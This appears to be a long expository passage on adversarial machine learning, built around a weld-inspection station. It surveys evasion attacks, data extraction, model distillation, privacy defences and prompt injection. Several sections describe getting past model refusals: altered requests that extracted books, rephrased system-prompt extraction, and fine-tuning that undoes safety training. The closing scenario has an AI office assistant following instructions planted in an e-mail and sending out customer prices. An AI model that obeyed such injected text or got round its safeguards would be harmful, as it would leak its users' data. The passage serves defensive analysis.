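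Deep networks behave almost linearly over small enough changes to the input, so the gradient can take the place of the weights. It measures how much the model's error would grow if each pixel changed slightly. The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by e in the direction that increases the error. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and trims any change that exceeds the limit.

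### What the attacker needs to know

Computing a gradient requires the model's parameters. An attacker without them can submit pictures and observe the station's answers. If the station reports a confidence, such as "crack, 83%", the attacker can estimate the gradient by making many slight changes to a picture and checking whether the figure falls each time.

If the station reports only "pass" or "reject", the attacker can start from a picture that passes and gradually change it to resemble the picture of the cracked weld, keeping each change only if the picture still passes. The result looks like the cracked weld but narrowly passes.

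In a transfer attack, the attacker develops the input on a substitute model and so needs no contact with the station beforehand. This often works because different models learn similar decision boundaries.

| Method | What the attacker needs | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | The model's parameters | Keeping the model file secret |
| Queries with scores | Many submissions and the confidence for each | Hiding or rounding scores, limiting queries |
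| Queries with verdicts only | Many submissions and the final answers | Limiting queries |
| Transfer | A similar model | Using a model unlike the public ones |

Attacks developed on one model can be unreliable against others. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of an older attack that makes a detector report a stop sign where there is none. It succeeded 98.6% of the time on the detector used to create it, but less than 5% of the time on most others. The researchers' own attack, DiffSign, had an average success rate of 82.7% across eight detectors. It uses an image generator to produce whole pictures with sign-like shapes and colours, whereas the older attack adjusts individual pixels and fits one detector too closely.

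### Signs that fool cars

Most attackers have to change the scene instead of the digital image. These physical attacks must work from different distances and angles and in different light. Attackers therefore simulate many views and search for a pattern that works in most of them. Early examples included printed glasses frames that misled face recognition and black-and-white stickers on road signs. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) also lists attacks on sign recognition with shadows and laser beams, neither of which requires knowledge of the model's parameters.

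Many of these attacks are much less effective on commercial systems than in the laboratory. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. Some attacks worked every time against certain functions but not against others, and the overall success rate was much lower than expected. One likely reason is that commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, so an attacker has to hide it continuously as the car approaches.

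The same memory may help an attacker who wants a car to detect a sign that isn't there, since detecting it briefly may be enough. Ma and colleagues tried this on two production cars, driving past each fake sign ten times per set-up. In 97% of runs, the car displayed the sign the attackers had chosen, either a 5 km/h speed limit or a children's crossing. The pictures resembled street art or advertising. In a survey of 121 people, only 21% thought a DiffSign picture contained a real stop sign. But only 41% thought such a picture was likely to appear in daily life, so most people might have found it odd.

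The test on real cars measured only what appeared on the display. In a separate simulation of a self-driving car, the fake stop sign caused an unnecessary stop in all ten runs. Older attacks never did, because they fooled the detector only at close range, too late for the car to react.

A mistake by the detector does not always change how a car drives, because the car also tracks objects over time and plans its route. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks caused more than 70% of detections to fail but had no effect on the complete driving system. Attacks may be more effective when the attacker can keep adjusting the image the car sees. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes a vehicle that drives ahead of a self-driving car and changes the pattern it displays according to the car's position. In simulation, this attack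 led the car to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes.

### Faces on phones and panes of glass

Attackers have a motive to fool face recognition because it controls access to buildings and accounts. In *From Pixels to Reality* (Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues, 2026), volunteers held a phone near their mouths while a commercial face-recognition camera tried to identify them. The phone showed a pattern that the researchers had computed on three public models. The best version prevented correct identification in 56% of attempts, compared with 24 to 28% for older attacks. Blank screens and random patterns had no such effect.

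With only five volunteers and one camera, the exact rate means little. The attack is also of limited use, since it stops an authorised person from being recognised but doesn't let an outsider in. It would matter more where someone wants to avoid recognition, for example by a system that checks faces against a watch list.

In *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) tried impersonation with a 19th-century stage trick. They placed an angled sheet of glass in front of a camera to reflect a face from a tablet onto the face behind the glass. This requires no knowledge of the model and no computation. They tested five open-source face matchers, each set to wrongly match 5% of pairs of different people. The most vulnerable matcher accepted 32.75% of the frames as someone else, and 99 of the 100 attack videos contained at least one such frame.

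However, this matcher recognised the face on the tablet in only 6.7% of frames. In another 25.3% it matched a third person who was not in the picture. That is useful to an intruder who only needs to pass as anyone on a list, but much less useful to one who needs access to a particular person's account. A 5% false-match rate is also far looser than a secure door would normally use. At 1%, the same matcher never recognised the face on the tablet, though another matcher still did in 7.3% of frames.

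The researchers also tested three programs that check whether a camera is looking at a live person. These accepted about 80 to 96% of the attack frames. But the face behind the glass was a photograph on a laptop screen, and the programs accepted 90 to 95% of those photographs even without the attack. They were evidently poor at spotting screens in this set-up, so the result is weak evidence of whether the reflection would defeat a good liveness check.

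### Inputs that exhaust computing power

Some crafted inputs make a model use more computation without changing its answer. Vassilev and colleagues call these energy-latency attacks and report that such attacks need only query access and affect many vision and language tasks.

An image classifier does roughly the same arithmetic for every picture, so a crafted picture can do little to slow it down. Many object detectors are easier to slow down because they propose overlapping boxes around possible objects and then compare the boxes to remove duplicates. A crafted picture can produce far more boxes than an ordinary one, and comparing every pair takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 boxes but about 50 million for 10,000. Language models generate their answers piece by piece, so a question that provokes a very long answer also takes more computing power.

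A maker can cap the number of boxes, the length of answers and the time for each request. But if the station drops the extra boxes, an attacker might fill the picture with false ones so that the box around a real crack is lost. A picture that reaches the cap should therefore go to a person. So should a picture that the station runs out of time to check, because a part that moves on without a verdict has in effect passed.

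### Training on attacks, and what it costs

Adversarial training attacks the model while it is still learning. For each training picture, the program searches for a harmful change within the limit and then trains the model to give the correct answer anyway. In the notation used for poisoning, with θ for the parameters, the maker's problem is:

Choose θ to minimise the average, over all training pictures, of the largest loss that any change d within the limit can cause.

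The program cannot find the largest loss exactly, so it uses an attack such as projected gradient descent. If that attack takes ten steps, training needs roughly eleven times as much computing as usual. Stronger attacks during training generally produce a more resistant model.

Models built to resist these attacks make more mistakes on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss of accuracy for 186 models from RobustBench, a public ranking of models tested against the same four attacks. The most resistant model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, classified 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly and 75.28% under attack. The best ordinary model classified 99.5% of unaltered pictures correctly, so replacing it with the resistant one would raise the number of errors per 1,000 unaltered pictures from 5 to 64.

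The averages are considerably worse. CIFAR-100 has 100 categories of small pictures, and ImageNet has 1,000 categories of larger photographs.

| Test, with largest change per colour value | Best ordinary model, unaltered pictures | Resistant models, unaltered pictures (average) | Resistant models, under attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 out of 255 | 99.5% | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8 out of 255 | 96.1% | 66.6% | 32.1% |
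| ImageNet, 4 out of 255 | 91.0% | 73.1% | 46.7% |

Part of the gap arises because the best ordinary models use better designs. When Bunzel compared each resistant model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the resistant models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The ranked models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. A maker would still have to measure the loss of accuracy on its own welds. The figures also cover only resistance to small changes spread across a picture, not to a sticker or a bright lamp.

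### Filters and second sensors

Input filtering cleans or checks each picture before it reaches the model, which stays unchanged. Blurring or compressing a picture can remove an attacker's fine pattern, but also real details such as a fine crack. Ma and colleagues found that most simple filters stopped some of their fake signs only at high strength, and many attacks still got through.

The researchers also tested three programs that look for suspicious patches. NutNet reduced the attack's success rate to 44%, the lowest of the three, but the sign detector then found only 4% of genuine signs. With NAPGuard, the sign detector still found 97% of genuine signs, but the attack succeeded 83% of the time. A manufacturer that compared only attack success rates would have chosen NutNet and made its product useless.

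Filters have a poor record against adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs to defeat a specific defence. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study in which attacks got past ten methods of detecting adversarial examples and another in which attacks broke 13 defences.

A second sensor makes the attacker's task harder if it measures something different. For example, a laser scanner could measure the height of the weld seam, which a chalk mark barely changes. A second camera of the same type, running the same model, would add much less protection. Vassilev and colleagues note that models combining several kinds of data resist some attacks better, but that researchers have fooled them by attacking every kind of data at once.

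Adding sensors increases false alarms. If a camera and a scanner each wrongly reject 2% of sound welds, independently of each other, a station that requires both to accept a weld will reject almost 4% of sound welds. The factory could send parts on which the two sensors disagree to an inspector instead of scrapping them.

### What a smoothing guarantee covers

Adversarial training shows that a model withstood the attacks its maker tried, while randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee against every change below a certain size. In randomised smoothing, the system makes many copies of a photograph and adds random noise to each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. It then runs the model on all the copies and takes the most common answer.

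Suppose the model answers "reject" on a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half. An attacker who changes the photograph by a distance r shifts all the noisy copies by the same distance. In the worst case, this lowers the share of "reject" answers to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/s). Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The majority holds as long as that share stays above one half, so no change shorter than the following radius can alter the verdict:

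R = s × Φ⁻¹(p)

With s = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64. The station estimates p from a limited number of copies, so it uses a cautious lower estimate, and the guarantee holds with high probability.

The radius limits the overall length of the change, with each colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, a length of 1.73, which exceeds the radius. A change spread evenly over a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels stays within the radius only if each value moves by less than about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 255. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the changes of 4 or 8 in the tests above, or the larger changes caused by a sticker, a shadow or moving the camera.

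The guarantee also covers only whether the verdict stays the same. If the model wrongly passes the original photograph, the guarantee applies equally to that wrong answer. More noise can extend the radius, but noise of 0.5 is half the range from black to white and could hide a hairline crack. The method typically certifies only some pictures. Running the model hundreds or thousands of times for each weld may also be too slow for a production line.

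Formal verification uses the network's arithmetic, rather than noise, to prove that no change to the input within a set limit can alter the answer. Vassilev and colleagues report that it needs a lot of computation, scales poorly to large networks and supports only certain operations.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Much of this research assumes an attacker with mathematical skill and a suitable model to practise on. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers usually use easier methods. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no evidence of a real incident caused by adversarial examples.

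Researchers examined web pages that a security company's phishing detector could not classify with confidence in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a smaller group that the researchers studied by hand, the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and there was no sign that they had used optimisation.

The researchers' explanation is cost. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winners needed 320 and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on what they knew about phishing. Real products can be harder to query than a contest detector. Facebook's spam defence, for example, doesn't respond instantly, and an attacker has to get past several layers, some of which block mass querying. Yet of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019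 and 2021, only three gave a cost in money.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) considers software that looks for intruders in network traffic. Outsiders normally cannot see or query the model in such software. The paper describes the most practical attack as making simple changes without any knowledge of the model. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases and finds that many were demonstrations by academics with no clear criminal motive.

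Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot yet prove their claim. An incident database contains only what someone noticed and reported, and a cracked weld that passed because of a pen mark would probably look like an ordinary inspection error. Their evidence is strongest for phishing and spam, where attackers can try many variations with little effort. It is less informative about a supplier who wants one batch of parts to pass.

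Simple attacks that don't require calculating a gradient can also do real damage. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in order to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. Methods included masks, deepfakes and photographs of other people. US prosecutors later said that a man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

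An attacker can also search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps the version that works best and repeats the process. Attackers can also leave the mathematics to someone else. Leonenkova and colleagues built a website that takes a portrait and returns patterns within an hour, so the person at the camera only has to hold up a phone showing one.

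A maker should therefore start by defending against cheap attacks, such as those using marks, lamps, masks and photographs, many of which fall outside the limits that adversarial training and smoothing cover. Hiding confidence scores and limiting queries cost little and stop some attackers, though a well-informed attacker can get around them. Adversarial training is harder to justify because it lowers the accuracy of weld inspection even if no one ever attacks the station. It makes most sense where someone who can alter the image itself would gain a lot from a wrong verdict.

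## Extracting training data and copying models

An attacker can also study the model's answers without changing them. In this kind of attack, called a confidentiality attack, the attacker may want a training photograph, the assistant's hidden instructions, or enough information about the model to build a copy. The factory might never notice, because the weld station would still reject cracked welds.

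| Attack | What the attacker sends | What comes back | What the attacker can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | A record the attacker already has | The model's confidence | Whether the record was in the training set |
| Model inversion | A picture, adjusted step by step | The confidence for one class | What a typical member of that class looks like |
| Extraction of memorised text | The opening of a text | A continuation | The rest of the text |
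| Model extraction | Many inputs | The model's answers | A model that behaves like the original |

### Was this record in the training set?

A model usually fits the examples it learned from better than new ones, and membership inference exploits the difference. Suppose a competitor has a photograph of a welded part and wants to know whether the station's maker trained on it, because that would reveal one of the maker's customers. The competitor submits the photograph, and the station returns "sound, 99.7%". If its confidence on new pictures of similar welds is typically only about 95%, the photograph was probably in the training set. In medicine, membership alone can be sensitive. If everyone in a training set has the same rare disease, knowing that someone's record is in it reveals their diagnosis.

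The simplest method that Vassilev and colleagues describe measures the model's loss on a record and concludes that the record was in the training data if the loss is below a fixed threshold. But some records are easy for any model, so a low loss may not show that the target model was trained on them. A more careful attacker trains shadow models that imitate the target model, some with the record in their training data and some without, and compares how the two groups respond to it. The original version needed thousands of shadow models. A later method, LiRA, needs fewer because it fits a bell curve to each group's scores and checks which curve better matches the target model's score.

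A serious attack of this kind can look harmless when rated by an obvious measure, its accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members. Guessing gets 50% on this measure. Suppose an attacker has 100,000 records, of which 1,000 were in the training set. A cautious attack flags 10% of the members (its true-positive rate) and 0.1% of the non-members (its false-positive rate). A careless attack flags 60% of the members and 40% of the non-members.

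| | Cautious attack | Careless attack |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged, of 1,000 | 100 | 600 |
| Non-members flagged, of 99,000 | 99 | 39,600 |
| Share of flagged records that are members | 50% | 1.5% |
| Accuracy on equal numbers of each | 55% | 60% |

The careless attack has the better accuracy but gives the attacker almost no information, since 1% of all the records were members anyway. The cautious attack produces a short list, and half the records on it are members. Accuracy on the full 100,000 records is no better a measure, because the cautious attack scores 99.0% and so would a program that flagged no records. A maker should therefore ask how many members an attack finds at a very low false-positive rate.

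Membership inference is hard to carry out against large language models. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran LiRA on models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. The attack worked, but in practical settings its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member above a random non-member, stayed below 0.7. Earlier attacks that saved compute by not training shadow models had done little better than chance. Because AUC is an average, a low figure does not rule out that the attack identifies a few records with confidence. A low AUC on language models is also weak evidence about a weld model that trains repeatedly on the same 51 photographs and may fit them very closely.

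A related attack, property inference, estimates a fact about the whole training set, such as what share of a customer's welds were cracked.

### Rebuilding the training data

Even simple statistics can reveal the records behind them. If a plant publishes the average defect rate of its ten suppliers and then the average for nine of them, anyone can work out the tenth supplier's rate. Dinur and Nissim showed in 2003 that an attacker with enough such statistics can rebuild much of a database. The US Census Bureau later studied the risk to its own data and, as a result, protected the 2020 census with differential privacy, a method explained below.

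Model inversion applies the idea to a trained classifier. The attacker starts with a blank or random picture, makes small changes, and keeps those that raise the model's confidence in one class. This resembles an evasion attack, but the attacker wants a typical picture of the class instead of a disguised one. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the result resembles the training images but does not reproduce any of them. A typical picture of a cracked weld is no secret, but if a face-recognition model has one class per employee, the attacker gets a likeness of an employee.

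Reconstructing training examples exactly requires more access. One attack recovers them from the parameters of simple networks. Another trains a second network to recover a missing example, but it assumes the attacker already has all the other examples.

A maker that prevents its model from memorising any training data may make it less accurate. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that a model sometimes has to memorise training labels to come close to the best possible accuracy. For example, if only one training picture shows a certain kind of crack, the model has to learn about that crack from that picture.

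### What language models remember

Language models can reproduce parts of their training data word for word. In the standard test, researchers give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly. Early attacks recovered hundreds of passages, some rare and sensitive, as *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) recounts. In 2023, researchers got ChatGPT to output training text by asking it to repeat a word such as "poem" forever.

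More recent attacks recover whole books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four commercial models the first sentence or two of a book and asked for an exact continuation. Two models complied. For the other two, the researchers altered the spelling, letter case and word order of the request until one version got through. They then kept asking for more, and counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. The results for the first Harry Potter book were:

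| Model | Altered requests tried | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

Each figure comes from a single run with settings chosen to suit that model, so the table is not a ranking of the four models. Most attempts on other books recovered 10% or less. The tests took place in August and September 2025, and all four companies have released newer models since. But when the researchers checked again three months after notifying the companies, the method still worked on some of the systems.

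A model that refuses to recite a text may still contain it. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, which is a normal task for a writing tool. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced 7.4% of the average test book, never more than 26 words at a time. After fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone, the three models reproduced an average of 48.5% of books by other authors, and a far higher share of some books.

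This measure is generous because it counts any run of five matching words in any of 100 attempts per excerpt, and runs of fewer than ten words made up about three quarters of the matches. Still, GPT-4o reproduced 69% of the children's novel *Coraline* in passages of more than 50 words. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect, so the researchers believe that training on real books restores the model's access to text it had already stored. Llama 3.1, whose developer publishes versions from before and after safety training, showed the same pattern. The version without safety training reproduced the books readily, the version with it reproduced hardly any of their text, and fine-tuning restored most of it.

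A maker that fine-tunes a purchased model for its maintenance assistant could therefore unintentionally weaken the supplier's safeguards. Liu and colleagues cite studies that found a similar effect with personal data.

Famous books are an easy target because the web contains many copies and quotations of them. These experiments do not show that an attacker could recover a maintenance report that appeared once in the training data. Short personal details may be more exposed. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) reports that birthdays, email addresses and home addresses were especially likely to leak in its tests.

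### Stealing the hidden instructions

The maker of an assistant usually puts instructions, called a system prompt, before every conversation. These may set out what the assistant can discuss or include data such as a customer's weld tolerances. A user can try to steal them by asking the assistant to repeat everything above the first question. If it refuses, the user can ask for a translation or a summary, which may work if the model has learned to refuse only the direct request.

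Better refusals would not fully solve the problem. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that models leaked secrets from their context even while correctly refusing to reveal them. A secret in the context slightly changes the probabilities of the words in other answers, and an attacker can train a program to read the secret from those changes. A program trained once on a public model works against all of that model's users. The experiments covered only digits and yes-or-no attributes, so it is unclear whether a whole system prompt would leak this way.

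A four-digit access code could, though. Passwords and keys belong in the software around the model, which can check a user's rights without passing any secrets to the model. Customer data that the assistant doesn't need belongs there too, especially since instructions injected into a document can make an assistant send out whatever it can read.

### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker can copy a linear model exactly with a handful of queries. Suppose a model computes:

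score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The attacker submits the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the model returns the scores 1, 4 and −1. The first score is b, so b = 1. Subtracting it from the other two gives w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −2. Copying such a model with n features takes n + 1 queries. The first published attacks of this kind copied several types of model from online services, including decision trees and neural networks.

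Deep networks are much harder to copy exactly. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that recovering the exact model is impossible and that even finding a functionally equivalent one can require a prohibitive amount of computing. Attackers usually settle for a model that gives the same answers most of the time. A competitor could run 50,000 photographs through a weld station and train its own model on the verdicts, without paying to have the photographs labelled. The copy could also serve as the substitute model in a transfer attack.

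An attacker who can get close to the machine has further options. Researchers have recovered simple neural networks from the electromagnetic signals a chip gives off while running them. A station on a customer's factory floor is more exposed to this attack than a server in a guarded data centre.

Training one language model on the outputs of another is called distillation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes it as a cheap way to pass skills from a large "teacher" model to a smaller "student". Developers routinely do this with their own models. Distillation becomes an attack when the teacher's owner has not agreed to it.

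Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step, which produced ready-made training examples. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

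In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI developers. It names six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to Anthropic's three. The agencies write that these companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, and that distillation is the "critical core" of their AI development. The volumes alone do not prove the latter claim, because they show how much text the companies collected but not how much of their models' ability came from it. The figures also come from a competitor and its government, and Anthropic uses its findings to argue for controls on chip exports.

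### Stealing the file itself

Attackers can copy a model through queries, without breaking into any system. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes operators who extracted protected reasoning, the working notes that a model makes before it answers. They manipulated their conversations with the model until it reproduced the notes, and did not break any encryption or get into a database.

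An intruder who copies the parameter file from a server gets the exact model, with white-box access to it, and can run it without limits or supervision. Query limits do not prevent this. Companies can defend against it with conventional cybersecurity measures, such as strict control over who can read the file, encryption, and alarms for large outgoing transfers.

The maker of a weld station has to consider both routes, because it ships the parameter file to customers inside the product. The maker can encrypt the file and keep the key in a tamper-resistant chip, but whoever operates the station can still feed it images and record the results.

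### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much a model can reveal about any single training record. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be any two data sets that differ in one record. M is differentially private with parameters ε and δ if, for every set S of possible results:

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

In other words, adding or removing one photograph can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ. The parameter ε is often called the privacy budget. If both parameters were 0, no record could influence the model, so it would learn nothing.

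The definition also limits membership inference. If S is the set of models on which an attack flags a given record, the attack's true-positive rate is at most e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus δ. The table applies this bound to the earlier example with 1,000 members, treating δ as negligible.

| ε | e^ε | Most members an attack can expect to flag at a false-positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
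| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 3 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 |
| 4.6 | 99 | 99 |
| 19.61 | About 330 million | All 1,000 |

The cautious attack, which found 100 members, is therefore only possible if ε is above about 4.6. The last row shows the ε that the US Census Bureau used in 2020. In theory, that value guarantees almost nothing, but the formula describes the worst case, and the real leakage may be far smaller. Vassilev and colleagues recommend also measuring the leakage, for instance by planting canaries (easily recognised made-up records) and checking whether traces of them appear in the model's output.

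The most common way to train with differential privacy limits how far each example can move the parameters at each step and then adds random noise. This makes the model less accurate. With hundreds of thousands of examples, the noise largely averages out, but with 51 photographs it would probably obscure what the model needs to learn. Accuracy is likely to fall most for rare defects, because the model learns to recognise them from only a few pictures.

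Differential privacy's guarantee also applies to single records, whereas a manufacturer's secret is often a component that appears in many records. If 20 photographs show the same unreleased component, a guarantee of ε = 1 per photograph weakens to ε = 20 for the component. Differential privacy doesn't stop anyone from copying the model, and studies have found that it fails against property inference. It also doesn't protect a system prompt, because the prompt is not training data.

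### Cheaper defences and their price

A query limit slows copying, but attackers can spread their queries over many accounts. In the campaigns that Anthropic described, 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts averaged fewer than 700 per account, and a limit low enough to prevent that would also stop many ordinary customers. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of near-identical prompts aimed at one skill. This is difficult too, because one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated requests. The weld station's maker can spot copying more easily because it knows roughly how many parts the line produces. If a station classifies far more pictures than that, the maker has reason to call the customer.

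Restricting the output gives the attacker less to learn from. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. OpenAI reported a similar improvement in November. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Both companies measured their own defences, and attackers have had little time to adapt.

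Some of these defences also have drawbacks for legitimate customers. O'Shei argues that customers need to see a model's reasoning to notice when an automated process is going wrong. On several models, Anthropic no longer lets new accounts edit the conversation around a block of reasoning, though it acknowledges that such edits have legitimate uses. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that the company's filters wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, but that customers may have to pay for a blocked request. At a weld station, hiding the confidence score makes it harder for inspectors to decide which parts to recheck. It offers only partial protection, because some membership attacks work with the verdict alone.

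The US agencies go further and advise AI companies to "subtly alter responses" to users they suspect of distilling their models. That may be tolerable for a chatbot, but a supplier of a product that inspects safety-related parts would be deliberately giving a customer worse inspection results if its suspicion were wrong.

Deduplication removes repeated texts or pictures before training. Research that Liu and colleagues cite links a language model's memorisation of a passage to how often the passage or a near-copy appears in the training data. Finding near-copies in a large data set takes computing time, and the filter may remove examples that were similar for a good reason. The researchers in the weld study, for instance, made the tenfold altered copies on purpose. Deduplication also can't protect a secret that the model memorises from a single appearance.

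Watermarking helps an owner prove copying after the fact. A language model can favour certain words in a pattern that only its owner knows how to check, and a model trained on enough of its text may pick up the pattern. A classifier's owner can teach it odd answers to a small set of secret pictures. If an independent model would give each odd answer about 5% of the time, it should match about one in a set of 20, so a rival product that matched 15 would suggest copying. But the copier may weaken the mark by rewording the text or training the model further, and the secret pictures work like a backdoor, so the owner deliberately builds errors into its product.

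### Trade secrets and personal data

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 protects information if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Parameters, training photographs and system prompts can all qualify. Access controls and query limits therefore matter legally as well as technically, because a maker that took no such steps may not be able to claim trade secret protection.

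Breaking into a server to copy a model's parameters is unlawful. It is less clear whether a competitor may buy a weld station and train a model on its verdicts, because the directive generally allows people to study and test a product they lawfully possess unless they have a duty not to. A maker that wants to prevent this should forbid it in the sales contract. Copyright may not help much. In *Stealing the mind of a machine*, Karim (2026) asks whether distillation is theft or just learning if nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs.

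The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when the data concern identifiable people, such as employees in a face-recognition system or inspectors named in a maintenance log. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, took the view that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of anyone extracting those data from it is insignificant. Membership and extraction tests can therefore help determine whether the GDPR covers the parameter file itself. If personal data leak, the company responsible for them must generally notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of the leak, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

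## Prompt injection and other exploitable model flaws

A language model can leak information that was never in its training data. Companies connect assistants to their e-mail, files and software tools, and an outsider who gets the model to read their text may be able to use those connections, usually through prompt injection. OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes lists of software security risks, ranked prompt injection as the top risk to language-model applications in 2025 and 2026. However, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports few incidents so far.

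### One channel for instructions and data

Suppose a worker asks the weld station's assistant to summarise a supplier's data sheet. The software joins three texts into one: the maker's instructions (s), the worker's request (u) and the data sheet (d). The model splits the result into tokens and computes how likely each possible next token is, given everything before it:

P(next token | s, u, d)

The software picks a token, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation. Every token in s, u and d goes through the same arithmetic. Special markers show where each text begins, and training teaches the model to give the maker's instructions more weight. But the model learns this weighting from examples, so it can fail on unusual text.

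Programmers largely solved SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. A standard language model has no separate input for data. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) adds that software can check a part number against a fixed format, but not free text.

Some tasks also require the model to follow instructions in a document, such as when a worker asks the assistant to go through the calibration steps in a manual. The model then has to identify which instructions the worker meant, and an attacker can write text that makes it identify the wrong ones. In June 2026, OWASP's Ariel Fogel still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

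### Direct and indirect injection

In the CEN-CENELEC draft, an injection is direct if the attacker enters the instructions into the system, and indirect if the instructions arrive in data that the system processes later. The draft also counts tampering with retrieval data as data poisoning.

Direct and indirect prompt injection usually have different victims. A direct attacker is typically a user who wants to get around the maker's restrictions. If the assistant can open only the files the user can already open, the attack gives them access to no new files. An indirect attacker is an outsider, but the assistant acts with the rights of whoever is using it, so an outsider with no account can reach whatever an employee using the assistant can reach.

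Some attacks of 2026 don't fully match either form. For example, some assistants let a link fill in their text box. When an employee clicks a link containing an attacker's instructions, the assistant receives them as if the employee had typed them. Under the draft's wording this looks like direct injection, even though the user is the victim. A maker that screens only retrieved documents would miss this attack.

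### An e-mail, private files and a way out

The company that makes the weld station might use an AI office assistant. Every morning, a sales clerk asks it to summarise new e-mail. It can also search the company's files and send messages.

Suppose a stranger sends a clerk an e-mail containing instructions meant for the clerk's AI assistant. The software retrieves this e-mail with the others and passes them all to the model. If the model follows the instructions, it searches the files for customer prices and sends them to an outside address, while the clerk may see only an ordinary summary.

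*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three conditions for stealing data through an AI assistant: the assistant can access private data, it reads text an attacker controls, and it can send data out. Removing any one of them stops the theft but makes the assistant less useful.

| Condition removed | Why the theft fails | What the clerk loses |
|---|---|---|
| Outside text | The stranger's instructions never reach the model | Summaries of customers' e-mail |
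| Private data | The model has no customer prices to send | Answers based on company files |
| A way out | The prices stay inside the company | Automatic replies and web research |

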